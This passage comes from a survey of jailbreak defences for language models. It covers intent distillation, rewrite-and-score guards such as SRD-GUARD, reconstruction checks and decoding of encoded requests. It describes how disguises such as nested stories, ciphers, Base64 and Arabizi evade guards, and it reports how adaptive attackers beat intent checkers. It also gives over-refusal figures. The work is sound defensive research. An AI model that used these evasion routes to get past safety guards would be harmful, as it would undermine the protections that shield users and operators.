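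2. The system puts a short prefix before each goal and sends the result to the target model as a new request.
3. If the model refuses any of these probes, the system rejects the original request. Otherwise, the target model answers the original.

With goals $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and a prefix $\pi$, the system refuses when

$$\max_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[T(\pi + s_i)\ \text{is a refusal}\big] = 1.$$

This resembles the maximum rule in guided search, but the goals are all parts of one interpretation of the request. If the distillation gets the user's intent wrong, there is no other interpretation to check it against.

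For the library, the detective's letter becomes "Who stole the necklace?", so the target model only has to recognise a plain request. The prefix makes this more reliable. For each model, the researchers compared 50 candidate prefixes on a validation set and chose the one that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping answers to harmless ones useful. On the open model Guanaco, "Can I" worked well, while longer and more polite prefixes led to fewer refusals of harmful requests.

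The evaluation of SAID covered six attacks on four open models from 2023 and scored harmfulness from 1 (safe) to 5. On Vicuna-7B, the mean score fell from 4.34 to 1.05 with SAID and to 2.73 with ordinary paraphrasing. The difference between the two methods was largest for DeepInception, which uses nested stories. Paraphrasing slightly raised the score for this attack, from 3.68 to 3.88, whereas SAID, which discards the story, reduced it to 1.00.

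SAID and Intention Analysis had almost the same harmfulness scores on three of the four models, and SAID was clearly better on Guanaco. SAID also reduced the quality of ordinary answers less. Llama 2's answers scored 4.06 out of 5 for quality without a defence, 4.00 with SAID and 2.41 with Intention Analysis. On Vicuna-7B, SAID raised the average time to generate a token to 1.32 times the undefended figure, and Intention Analysis raised it to 2.21 times. SAID's ratio can understate the user's wait, because the distillation and every probe must finish before the answer begins.

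There is less evidence on over-refusal. The harmless prompts used to choose the prefix were everyday instructions, and the quality scores came from a general benchmark. Neither shows how often SAID would refuse legitimate requests from chemists or security engineers. The system also detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so it could miss a refusal worded differently and let a harmful goal through.

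### Recognising the disguise first

The essence-driven defence identifies how a request is disguised before judging what it asks for. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that attackers can produce endless new prompts from a limited number of strategies.

They first had a language model summarise the strategies in a collection of known attacks and stored the summaries in a database. Each summary describes the method but leaves out the harmful topic. The summary for the detective's letter might read "asks for protected information inside correspondence between fictional characters".

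When a new request arrives, the model summarises the request's strategies in the same way. The system converts the summary into a list of numbers and looks for similar ones in the database. If any exceed a set similarity threshold, the system gives the model up to five of the closest attacks, with their summaries, as examples. The model then judges whether the new request hides a harmful aim or only resembles the attacks in style. If there is no close match, the model classifies the request without examples. This happens before the target model answers and takes at least two extra model calls.

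Xiang and colleagues used eight methods, including translation, ciphers and nested stories, to create new variants of the known attacks. With Qwen-Plus, 5.7% of the variants succeeded. The system wrongly flagged 2.2% of a difficult set of harmless prompts, which consisted of alarming-sounding questions and ordinary requests in jailbreak-style disguises. Intention Analysis flagged 34.9% of the same set.

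The final judgement is essential because a disguise is weak evidence of harm. Many people ask for letters between fictional characters, for example, with no hidden purpose. When Xiang and colleagues removed the final judgement and flagged any request whose summary closely matched one in the database, attack success rose to 35.4% and false alarms to 36.3%.

The good results also required a capable model. With Llama-3.1-8B in place of Qwen-Plus, attack success was 25.9% and false alarms were 17.2%. False alarms also varied with the number of examples. With Qwen-Plus, they were 7.6% with three examples, 2.2% with five and 10.2% with seven. The main results use the setting that performed best in these comparisons, so performance on new data is likely to be somewhat worse.

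### When the one reading is wrong

All these defences can fail in two places. The model may state an innocent intention for a harmful request, or state the right one and comply anyway. Let $a$ be the probability that the statement exposes the underlying request, $b$ the probability that the system refuses once it has, and $b_0$ the probability that it refuses without that help. The defence success rate for one attempt is

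$$ab + (1-a)b_0.$$

Suppose that $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.95$ and $b_0 = 0.1$. The system then stops 86.5% of single attempts. If an attacker makes 15 attempts with independent outcomes, the system stops all of them only 11% of the time. In practice, the outcomes of attempts at the same goal are correlated, but repeated attempts still give an attacker more chances to find a wording that the model misreads.

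This may explain part of the disagreement between tests of Intention Analysis. On Qwen2.5-14B, Luoyu Chen and colleagues found that 9.7% of PAIR attacks succeeded. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, Yeo and colleagues found a success rate of 89%, but they allowed up to 45 attempts at each goal and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked.

A model can also make the opposite error and mistake a harmless request for a harmful one. One test question from Yeo and colleagues was "How can I smash my exam next week", where "smash" means to do very well. Some of the older defences refused it or treated it as a question about cheating, while Intent-FT interpreted it correctly. If the first instruction tells a model to consider safety and legality, it encourages the model to find a problem, and that suspicion becomes part of the text the model processes before answering. A library chatbot told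 to check for hidden attempts to get spoilers might treat a question about the detective's childhood as an attempt to learn the ending.

Each of the later designs reduces this pressure. SAID's distillation instruction doesn't mention harm, Intent-FT trains the model on harmless requests, and the essence-driven defence shows its judge what real attacks look like. They also cause fewer problems for ordinary users, which fits this explanation, although no single experiment has compared all three.

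### What happens when attackers adapt

Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models*, found that reframed harmful requests can evade guards that look for intent. Their attacks succeeded 86.75% to 97.12% of the time against GPT-4o defended by intention analysis.

A separate intent checker has similar trouble with persistent attackers. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, 2026) placed a language model in front of GPT-4.1-mini to analyse each user's intent and refuse malicious requests. Two automated attacks that learn from failed attempts still succeeded on 48% to 78% of goals across four benchmarks, compared with 77% to 98% without the checker. Zhao and colleagues point out that such an attacker learns from every refusal that it should try something else. When they replaced refusals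 with harmless answers that made the attacks look successful, the attackers often stopped too early, so their success rates fell to between 6% and 40%.

The intent-aware designs differ in how far they were tested against attacks aimed at them. Yulong Chen and colleagues tested SAID on existing attacks and left attacks that target its distillation and probing for future work. Yeo and colleagues ran a more demanding test by letting PAIR and the suffix search query the defended model. The suffix search normally looks for prompt endings that make a model begin its answer with a chosen word, but an Intent-FT model always begins with an intention. They therefore changed the search to look for answers without refusal phrases, which may give it less guidance.

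Intent-FT is less effective against an attacker who has the model's weights and can weaken refusal by altering the model's internal activity. A mild alteration that worked on the original models was much less effective after Intent-FT, but a stronger one still produced many harmful answers. The stronger alteration also lowered Llama's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 70.3% to 60.7%.

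Xiang and colleagues report that neither PAIR nor GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates known jailbreak templates, succeeded against Vicuna-7B with the essence-driven defence. This is a substantial improvement against GPTFuzzer, which succeeded 98% of the time without a defence. The PAIR result is weaker evidence, because PAIR succeeded only 12% of the time without the defence. Both attacks also use familiar kinds of disguise, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot defend against strategies missing from its database.

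Luoyu Chen and colleagues built a defence that infers the request from the model's answer as well as the prompt. They tested it against an attacker with full access to the target model, who tried to make the words that carry the intent look unimportant to the defence. This worked, but the model's answers then tended to drift off topic or turn into gibberish. When the attacker also forced the answers to stay on topic, the defence could detect the intent again. Attack success stayed between 3.0% and 6.7% on Vicuna-7B, which is a good result, though the model is old and small.

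An operator with a narrow service can list the intents it allows instead of naming the hidden harm. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) works from such a list. The library could list opening hours, book recommendations and help with finding a shelf, and the guard could block the detective's letter because nothing on the list covers it. It would also block any harmless request the library forgot to list.

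The tests used recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, as attackers and gave them several turns to get past the guard. Once the attackers knew that a guard was present, knowing which model it used did not help them further. Knowing the list of allowed intents helped them most, but the guard still blocked more than 85% of attacks by the most capable attacker when it had the list's exact wording. The attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, so a willing human or a model without such safeguards might do better.

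## Scoring several plainer versions of the same request

Guided search avoids depending on a single statement of the user's intent, which may be wrong. *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) describes a complete guided-search system that sits between the user and the target model, reads only the text of the request and needs no training.

### How SRD-GUARD reaches a decision

SRD-GUARD first has DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in its reasoning mode, write five plainer versions of the request. Its instructions are to work out what the user ultimately wants and ask for it directly. It should drop stories, roles and claimed purposes that only disguise the request, but keep any context the task needs. It must not add aims or actions that the original lacks, or soften a harmful aim that the original states openly.

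The hard part is deciding which context to drop. "For a school play" may disguise harmful intent in one request and state the real purpose of another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no clear boundary in the wording separates the two cases, so the rewriting model has to judge each one.

Four small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen2.5 7B) then score the original and each rewrite from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for greater danger. Let version 0 be the original and versions 1 to 5 the rewrites, and write $s_{i,j}$ for the score that model $j$ gives to version $i$. The system calculates a joint score for each version, the mean of the rewrites' joint scores, and the difference between that mean and the original's score:

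$$S_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} s_{i,j}, \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} S_i, \qquad \Delta = S_{\text{var}} - S_0.$$

It then goes through these conditions in order and acts on the first that applies:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| The original or any rewrite scores 6 or more | Block the request |
| The original and all five rewrites score below 3 | Forward the original unchanged |
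| $\Delta > 0$ | Forward the highest-scoring rewrite with a safety warning |
| $\Delta \le 0$ | Forward the original with a safety warning |

Suppose the library visitor's request for the detective's letter scores 2.5, and its rewrites score 3.8, 4.6, 5.2, 4.1 and 4.8. No version reaches 6, so the system doesn't block the request. But every rewrite scores above 3, so the system doesn't forward the original unchanged. The rewrites have a mean of 4.5, which makes $\Delta = 2.0$. The target model therefore receives the rewrite that scored 5.2, perhaps "Tell me who stole the necklace", with a warning.

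If that rewrite had scored 6.1 instead of 5.2, the system would have blocked the request. The mean of the rewrites would have risen only to 4.68, but the system blocks a request if any single version scores 6 or above.

A single scorer affects the result much less than a single rewrite does, because the system averages the four scores for each rewrite and then takes the highest average. If three scorers give a rewrite 7 and the fourth gives it 2, the joint score is 5.75 and the request isn't blocked.

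Wang and colleagues forward the most dangerous version of an uncertain request because they found that the target model is more likely to recognise and refuse that version. The system thus leaves uncertain cases to the target model and shows it as clearly as possible what it is being asked to do.

This can give worse answers to users whose framing was genuine. A user who wanted the letter for a writing class might receive one sentence about the plot. The over-refusal rate doesn't include such cases, since the model did answer. The method also replaces the user's words whether $\Delta$ is 0.1 or 2.0.

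Rewriting can also show that a request is harmless. "How can I destroy my friends at the library's quiz night?" might score 4, while rewrites about winning a quiz score 1. Here $\Delta$ is negative, and the target model receives the original with a warning. But the system blocks any original that scores 6 or higher, even if its rewrites score much lower.

### Results on two target models

Wang and colleagues took 300 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and disguised each with three attacks. DeepInception uses nested stories, CIPHER uses encodings, and UNIATTACK is an automated attack designed to defeat several kinds of defence. To measure over-refusal, they used 300 harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of questions that sound dangerous.

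One target model was a version of Llama 3 8B without most of its safety training, and the other was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table compares SRD-GUARD with Intention Analysis, which has the target model state the user's intention before it answers. All figures are percentages, and those for the attacks are defence success rates.

| Target model | Defence | UNIATTACK | CIPHER | DeepInception | Mean | Over-refusal |
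|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | SRD-GUARD | 91.00 | 85.00 | 98.33 | 91.44 | 8.00 |
| | Intention Analysis | 97.89 | 68.33 | 87.56 | 84.59 | 45.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SRD-GUARD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.00 |
| | Intention Analysis | 97.50 | 99.17 | 99.50 | 98.72 | 38.33 |

SRD-GUARD's main advantage is that it refuses far fewer harmless requests. On DeepSeek, SRD-GUARD and Intention Analysis stopped almost the same share of attacks, but Intention Analysis refused more than three times as many harmless requests. Without a defence, the Llama model refused 5.67% of the harmless requests and DeepSeek refused 10%. SRD-GUARD raised each rate by only about two percentage points.

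DeepSeek probably did better than Llama because of the uncertain cases. When SRD-GUARD forwards a plain harmful request with a warning, a model with safety training will usually refuse it. A model without that training may answer, and the plainer wording could make its answer more useful to the attacker.

When the researchers removed the rewrites and scored only the original request, mean defence success fell to 50.66% on Llama and 64.52% on DeepSeek. Over-refusal hardly changed on Llama (8.47%) and rose to 16.5% on DeepSeek. In this test, then, the rewrites exposed many more attacks without causing more refusals of harmless requests.

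When Llama 3 8B alone replaced the four scorers, it tended to give high scores, so the system stopped every UNIATTACK prompt on both target models. The system also refused 37% of the harmless requests on Llama and 50% on DeepSeek.

### Choosing the number of rewrites and scorers

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of rewrites and scorers, using the CIPHER attack and the uncensored Llama model. They used five rewrites when varying the number of scorers, and four scorers when varying the number of rewrites. The table gives their results in per cent.

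| Number | Defence success with this many rewrites | Over-refusal with this many rewrites | Defence success with this many scorers | Over-refusal with this many scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 24 | 75 | 37 |
| 2 | – | – | 71 | 17 |
| 3 | 81 | 16 | 74 | 26 |
| 4 | – | – | 85 | 8 |
| 5 | 85 | 8 | 66 | 32 |
| 7 | 82 | 12 | – | – |

Defence success was three points lower with seven rewrites than with five, but this difference may be due to chance. The margins of error reported for the main results are consistent with 900 trials of the complete system and only about 200 of each reduced version. If the test with seven rewrites was also that small, the difference is weak evidence that five rewrites work better.

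Over-refusal fell from 24% with one rewrite to 8% with five, a larger change that is harder to explain. Under SRD-GUARD's rules, each extra rewrite is another chance to reach 6 and block the request, so over-refusal should stay the same or rise. Perhaps the rewriting model writes more careful versions when it has to produce several.

As the panel grows from one scorer to five, over-refusal goes from 37% to 17%, 26%, 8% and then 32%, which suggests that the choice of models matters more than their number. Adding the fifth scorer, a small Microsoft model called Phi-3-Mini, quadrupled over-refusal and cut defence success by 19 points. The meaning of a score of 6 depends on the models that give it, so an operator who changes the panel should also reset the thresholds.

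### How strong the evidence is

All three attacks were fixed in advance, so none adapted to SRD-GUARD. DeepInception and CIPHER date from 2023. UNIATTACK is newer, but a group that included some of SRD-GUARD's researchers designed it before this defence appeared. An adaptive attacker could try to mislead the rewriting model, or keep changing a request until every version scored below 6. When the system forwards a rewrite, the answer would also show the attacker how the system had interpreted the request.

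The perfect score on DeepSeek also calls for caution. With no failures among 300 independent prompts, the true failure rate for that kind of attack could still be about 1%, and a determined attacker can make many more than 300 attempts.

Wang and colleagues say they based the thresholds of 3 and 6 on the scoring criteria, and they report no tuning. This means they didn't fit the thresholds to the test data, but also that nobody knows whether 5 or 7 would have worked better. They did compare different numbers of rewrites and scorers on one of the tests they report as a main result, so the figures of 85% and 8% for CIPHER on Llama are the best of several attempts and may be somewhat too favorable.

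Language models are also poor at stating precise scores. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of getting a safety score from the open model QwQ-32B. They either asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 or read the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe". They set the threshold for each method so that at most 1% of safe texts caused a false alarm.

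On four collections of user requests, the stated scores caught 4.7% to 35.4% of the harmful ones when the model answered without reasoning first, while the probabilities caught 23.2% to 54.1%. On all five collections of answers, the stated scores caught nothing. The two methods ranked texts similarly, but the model used only a few distinct numbers, so no threshold could separate the most suspicious texts from the rest.

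Averaging four scorers gives SRD-GUARD a finer scale, which should help. Its 8% over-refusal rate is still far above the 1% limit that Chegini and colleagues used, although it was measured on OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests are meant to be difficult. Wang and colleagues didn't test SRD-GUARD on everyday requests, which make up most of what a public chatbot receives.

### What happens when one alarm is enough

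SRD-GUARD blocks a request if any version reaches 6. To see why this rule is attractive, suppose that a guard catches a disguised harmful request 40% of the time from any one view. If the guard reads six views and its errors on them are independent, it catches the request with probability

$$1 - (1-0.4)^6 \approx 95.3\%.$$

False alarms grow in the same way, so a rate of 0.5% for each view becomes about 3.0% for six.

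Suppose again that one request in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, scoring six views instead of one catches 55 more of the 100 harmful ones but wrongly flags about 24,600 more harmless ones. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.5%, the defender would have to raise the threshold until each view wrongly flagged only about one in 1,200 harmless requests. Each view would then catch fewer than 40% of the harmful ones.

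In practice, the versions are not independent. The same model writes all the rewrites from the same text, so if it accepts a harmful request's innocent framing in one rewrite, it is likely to do so in the others. The same scorers also read every version, and if they misjudge a topic in one wording, they will often misjudge it in another.

Suppose half of all disguised requests are easy to expose, so any view reveals them 80% of the time, and no view ever reveals the other half. Each view then catches 40% of requests on average. Six views together catch nearly all the easy requests and none of the hard ones, for a total of about 50%, instead of the 95% they would catch if their misses were independent. More rewrites of the same kind would not raise the total above 50%.

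Correlation also limits false alarms. If all false alarms come from 1% of harmless requests, and each view of those requests has a 50% chance of setting one off, the false alarm rate is 0.5% with one view and just under 1% with six. This may be one reason the rewrites added so little over-refusal in the tests of SRD-GUARD.

Using several scorers doesn't make the errors independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. To measure the overlap, Kohli used a standard formula for the effective number of independent votes:

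$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge on one of the three datasets, and 2.5 and 6.5 points less accurate on the other two.

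These tasks have little to do with safety, so the correlation could differ for SRD-GUARD's scorers. If it were the same, the four scorers would be equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a fifth would add about 0.1, which is too little to make up for including a poor scorer in the average.

Some of the variation in scores between versions also comes from the scorer, not the request. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models on paraphrases of a model's answers. In one example, a guard gave two ordinary refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41, where 1 means safe. The second score was low enough for the guard to label that refusal unsafe.

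At least one paraphrase reversed the label in no more than 0.8% of cases when a guard was confident that an answer was safe, but in 36% to 75% of cases when it was confident that an answer was unsafe. If guards treat requests the same way, scoring extra versions of a request should expose many missed attacks and cause few new false alarms. However, some of the "unsafe" labels may have been mistakes that the paraphrases corrected, as the refusal example suggests.

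### Checking what a rewrite loses

SRD-GUARD depends on a rewriting model to recognise the underlying request. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can detect an attack even when this step fails. It checks each request in two ways at once.

DoubtProbe runs two checks on a request and blocks it if either check flags it. In the first, one model breaks the request into a structured list of its parts, and a second model reconstructs the request from that list alone. A third model compares the original, the list and the reconstruction, and flags the request if something important is missing or has changed. In the second check, a model reads the original request directly and judges whether it is harmful.

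Suppose the list for the detective's letter includes "a letter from a detective to an old friend" but omits that the letter must explain how the case ended. The request reconstructed from that list will then be for an innocent letter, and comparing it with the original can reveal that the ending is missing. The second model must work without the original, because it could otherwise put the ending back and hide the omission.

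Yin and colleagues tested DoubtProbe with Qwen2.5-72B on nine sets of attacks. The mean attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 3.3%. The system refused 2.2% of everyday instructions and 1.6% of harmless requests that sound suspicious. The 1.6% rate is lower than SRD-GUARD's over-refusal rates, but both defences added about two percentage points to the undefended model's rate. The undefended Qwen model refused none of the suspicious-sounding requests, while the undefended models in the SRD-GUARD test refused 5.67% and 10%.

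DoubtProbe increased response time by only about 5% in a small test. The target model starts writing while the checks run, and the system holds back the answer until the checks finish. SRD-GUARD can't save time this way, because it may have to change the request before the target model sees it. It also needs 24 scores for every request, four for each of six versions.

The two checks catch different attacks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for three of the test sets: role-play prompts from online communities, PAIR prompts, and requests hidden in ciphers and computer code.

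| Defence | Role-play | PAIR | Ciphers and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 45.1 | 15.2 |
| Reconstruction only | 42.3 | 34.2 | 0.4 |
| Direct judgement only | 32.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| Both | 24.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

Reconstruction works well when an attack scatters its meaning across a complicated structure, because some of the pieces tend to get lost in the rebuilding. It hardly helps with role-play, because a model can break a fluent story into parts and rebuild it intact. The direct judgement does better on role-play, though about a quarter of those prompts still get past both checks combined.

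The full system reduced the success of role-play prompts by 17.9 percentage points, which is more than the two checks should achieve together. Alone, they reduced it by 0.5 and 10.2 points, so blocking a prompt when either check flags it should give a reduction of at most 10.7 points. Some of the extra improvement must come from variation between runs or from a difference in the set-up.

Reconstruction alone refused 1.6% of harmless requests, and direct judgement alone refused 1.3%. If their errors were independent, the combined rate would be about 2.9%, but the full system refused 1.9%. The two checks therefore seem to wrongly refuse many of the same harmless requests, which limits the false alarms from combining them, while each catches attacks that the other misses. A defender who combines several views should look for this pattern, which is more likely when the views come from different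 methods than when one model writes five rewrites.

Unlike SRD-GUARD, DoubtProbe has been tested against attacks that adapt to its decisions. Yin and colleagues ran three automated attacks directly against the defended system, using 100 harmful goals. LLM-Fuzzer succeeded on 4% of the goals, PAIR on 10% and AutoDAN on 22%. The system still stopped most attempts, but AutoDAN's success rate was far above the 3.3% average for fixed prompts.

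### Searching once before deployment

Searching separately for every request takes a lot of computation. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) searches once, before the system goes into use, for a rule that inserts punctuation marks at certain relative positions in a prompt, such as a third of the way through. The system then applies this rule to every request and passes the result to the target model.

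Genetic programming, a search method that imitates natural selection, finds the rule. The search starts with 50 random rules and tests each on 230 prompts, which are ten harmful requests in their plain form and under each of 22 attacks. A judge model scores the answers from 0 for no help to 10 for full compliance. The search keeps the best rules, swaps parts between them and makes some random changes, for 105 generations. By this count, it needs about 1.2 million answers from the target model and as many judgements, but afterwards each request needs only one quick edit.

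On 33 open models, the rule lowered the average harmfulness of answers to attacks from 6.65 to 4.48. The share of these answers that scored 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. The usefulness of answers to short, harmless questions fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35 on the same scale.

Like SmoothLLM, AlcaTRAz disturbs the surface of the text in the hope that the disguise will stop working, without trying to find the underlying request. More than a quarter of the attacks still obtained a highly harmful answer, and attacks that optimise a suffix by random search were among the most resistant. Reš and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew the rule, and they don't claim that it would withstand one. A fixed rule is an easy target because an attacker who learns it can apply it to every draft before sending anything.

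It is also unclear whether the search was necessary. Reš and colleagues didn't compare the learned rule with inserting the same amount of punctuation at random, a comparison they call the "decisive missing experiment". The same judge guided the search and produced the final scores, so the rule may partly exploit quirks in that judge's scoring.

### Whether a deeper search would help

SRD-GUARD's search is shallow because it stops after five rewrites. A deeper search could take the most revealing rewrite, produce new versions of it and repeat. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about the value of depth, but its search was over the model's possible answers rather than versions of the request.

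The experiment compared three standard methods. Best-of-N sampling writes several complete answers and returns the one that a safety model scores highest. Beam search builds several answers in parallel and keeps the safest partial answers at each step. Monte Carlo tree search treats possible continuations as branches of a tree and looks ahead to decide which to explore. The attack forced the target model, Llama 3 8B, to begin its answer with words that complied with the harmful request.

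With no defence, the attack succeeded 89.7% of the time on the harder of two test sets. With the same amount of computation for each defence, Monte Carlo tree search lowered the rate to 79.4%, beam search to 75.8% and best-of-N sampling to 58.2%. Best-of-N, the simplest method, did best because it calls the safety model only once per answer, while the other two call it at every step. Giving beam search four options at each step instead of two lowered the attack success rate from 78.1% to 56.2%, but took 2.6 times as much computation.

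Qiu and colleagues then trained a safety model that scores every possible next token in a single call. Scoring now took so much less compute that deeper search became worthwhile, and a form of beam search reduced attack success to 40.9%, well below the rate with best-of-N.

This result applies only partly to requests. A search over answers chooses among thousands of possible tokens at every step, while a search over requests compares a few complete texts. But scoring also accounts for much of SRD-GUARD's computation. A second round of five rewrites would raise the number of scores from 24 to 44, and it couldn't begin until the first round had finished.

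A deeper search over requests also risks adding a harmful aim, because that is the easiest way to make a rewrite look more dangerous. A question about the detective's childhood could become a question about his motives, then his suspects and finally the thief. Each step is small, but the visitor never asked the last question. SRD-GUARD forbids such additions only in its instructions to the rewriting model. The more rounds a system runs and the more strongly it favours high scores, the more it needs a separate check that each version still matches the original.

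A defender can reduce this problem by looking for the most accurate reading of a request instead of the most alarming one. In *ARMOR*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer in three steps. The model identifies the disguise using a list of known strategies, states the underlying request, and checks that request against a safety policy. Because the researchers knew the true disguise and request for each training example, they could train a second model to score each step's accuracy.

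In use, the system can sample several versions of each step and keep the best-scoring one, or sample several complete analyses and choose among them. On a set of prompts that were especially difficult for ARMOR, both methods raised the share of safe responses as the number of samples grew, from 74% to 92% with 16 samples. Both methods search over interpretations of the request, so they are closer to SRD-GUARD than the search over answers is, and here beam search did help.

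Zhao and colleagues ran this test only on harmful prompts. Without the extra search, ARMOR answered 86% of a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, compared with 96.8% for the model it was built from. A scorer that rewards accuracy should in principle also help the model recognise that such questions are harmless, but confirming this would require a test on legitimate requests.

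## Translating encoded requests back into plain language

A visitor could ask the library's chatbot "Who stole the necklace?" with every word spelled backwards. A guard trained on ordinary English may pass this as harmless nonsense, even if it would block the plain question, because it checks the text without decoding it. The target model then reverses the letters and names the thief. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) calls this weakness the decode gap.

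A guard can block far fewer harmful requests when they are translated or encoded. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama Guard 3, an open guard from Meta, blocked 82% of harmful requests in plain English. It blocked 33% in Zulu, 5% in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and 3% in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

An encoding helps an attacker only if the target model can decode it. Qwen2.5-VL, a small model that accepts text and images, can't decode Base64, so even with no guard it gave a harmful answer to only one of 100 harmful requests in Base64. The dangerous encodings are those that the target can decode and the guard can't. They are hard to rule out when the guard uses much less compute than the target. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic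 assumption, that a filter running much faster than the model it protects cannot in general reject every adversarial prompt.

### Models that can read a request but don't refuse it

Target models also refuse encoded requests less often than plain ones. One possible reason is that they don't understand the text. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested this on ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using the same 200 harmful requests in three pairs of written forms:

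- Arabic script and Arabizi, the informal spelling in Latin letters that many Arabic speakers use online.
- Hindi in its usual Devanagari script and in ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing it in Latin letters.
- English and Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits.

The table shows what the models did with these requests, as average percentages over the ten models.

| Written form | Refused | Wrote about something else | Answered on topic | Wrote unusable text |
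|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Arabizi | 25.4 | 64.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Devanagari | 92.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| ITRANS | 31.8 | 57.5 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| English | 98.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Leetspeak | 47.8 | 51.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

When encoding a request stopped a model from refusing, the model usually produced off-topic text rather than harmful help. About three-quarters of the replies to Arabizi requests weren't refusals, but fewer than 1% contained specific, usable harmful content. The highest share for any combination of model and encoding was 4.5%. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would therefore greatly overstate the danger. Bin Safi capped these replies at 96 tokens, which could have cut off some harmful answers, but a smaller test with up to 256 tokens gave similar results.

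To check whether the models understood the requests, Bin Safi used two tests that don't require an answer to the request, so a refusal can't affect the score. In one, the model rewrites the text in its original script, and a program compares the result with the correct version. Five of the six models tested on ITRANS did this well, with an average character similarity of 0.77 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

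The other test shows the model an encoded request and four possible meanings, including three wrong ones that closely resemble the right one. Bin Safi reads the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. Small models tend to favour particular letters, so Bin Safi repeats each question with the correct option in each position in turn.

Qwen3-4B chose the correct meaning of Arabizi requests 78.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. But it refused only 5% of Arabizi requests, compared with 94% in Arabic script. It might have matched the sounds of the Arabizi text to those of the Arabic options without interpreting either. English options rule this out, and with them it still chose correctly 56.5% of the time. Assuming it guessed at random on the requests it couldn't interpret, it interpreted about 42% correctly, far more than the 5% it refused.

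The other models showed the same pattern. In the 12 combinations of model and encoding that passed a check on the question format, the models identified what a request meant more often than they refused it or answered on topic. The difference ranged from 22 to 80.5 percentage points. The models refused only 18% of the requests whose meaning they could identify, compared with 8% of the others.

This suggests a simple remedy of making the model decode the request before answering. Bin Safi asked five models to rewrite each request in its original script, then sent each model its own output as a new request. Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and encoding, stayed the same in one and fell in three. They rose most for Gemma-3-4B on ITRANS, from 34% of requests to 86%.

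Each combination used only 50 requests, so two of the three falls in refusal rate amount to just one and three requests. The third was a real failure, in which Llama-3.2-3B refused 74% of Leetspeak requests when it read them directly but 42% after decoding them, because it decoded them badly. Across all 15 combinations, better decoding generally restored more refusals. But poor decoding didn't necessarily produce harmful answers. Models often turned a harmful Arabizi word into a harmless Arabic phrase and then answered the harmless version.

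More capable models may behave differently. Gemma-3-27B, the largest in the study, refused 74% of Arabizi requests, the most of any model, but it also had the highest rate of answers with specific harmful content, at 4%. A model that reads an encoding fluently is better able both to refuse a request and to help with it. Bin Safi didn't test frontier models, and the decoding experiment used no harmless requests, so it doesn't show how many legitimate users decoding would affect.

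### Whether the guard has read the text

A guard might also decode a request correctly and still label it safe. More training on which requests to block could fix that error, but it won't help a guard that can't decode the text. In that case, something else must decode it.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to separate these failures in two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a simple classifier on each guard's internal activity to detect harm in plain requests, then applied it to the activity produced by requests in 19 encodings. If the classifier still detected harm, the guard must have recovered some of the meaning.

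At first, the classifier seemed to work on 17 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard, but most of these results disappeared under stricter controls. For example, the harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, so the classifier could tell them apart without using their meaning. In the most striking early result, Llama Guard 3 appeared to recognise harm in 77% of requests written in a Caesar cipher while blocking none, but the model it is built on can't decode that cipher.

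Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each showed clear evidence of reading harmful text without blocking it for only one encoding, which inserts invisible characters into ordinary text. Llama Guard 3 blocked 83% of these requests and WildGuard 71%. In a further 8% and 7% of cases, respectively, the guard's activity carried the harmful content but its verdict was "safe". The guards blocked at most 2% of requests in true ciphers. The method couldn't establish whether they had read these requests, but this doesn't matter to a defender who decodes the text first.

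### Reversing encodings that the defender expects

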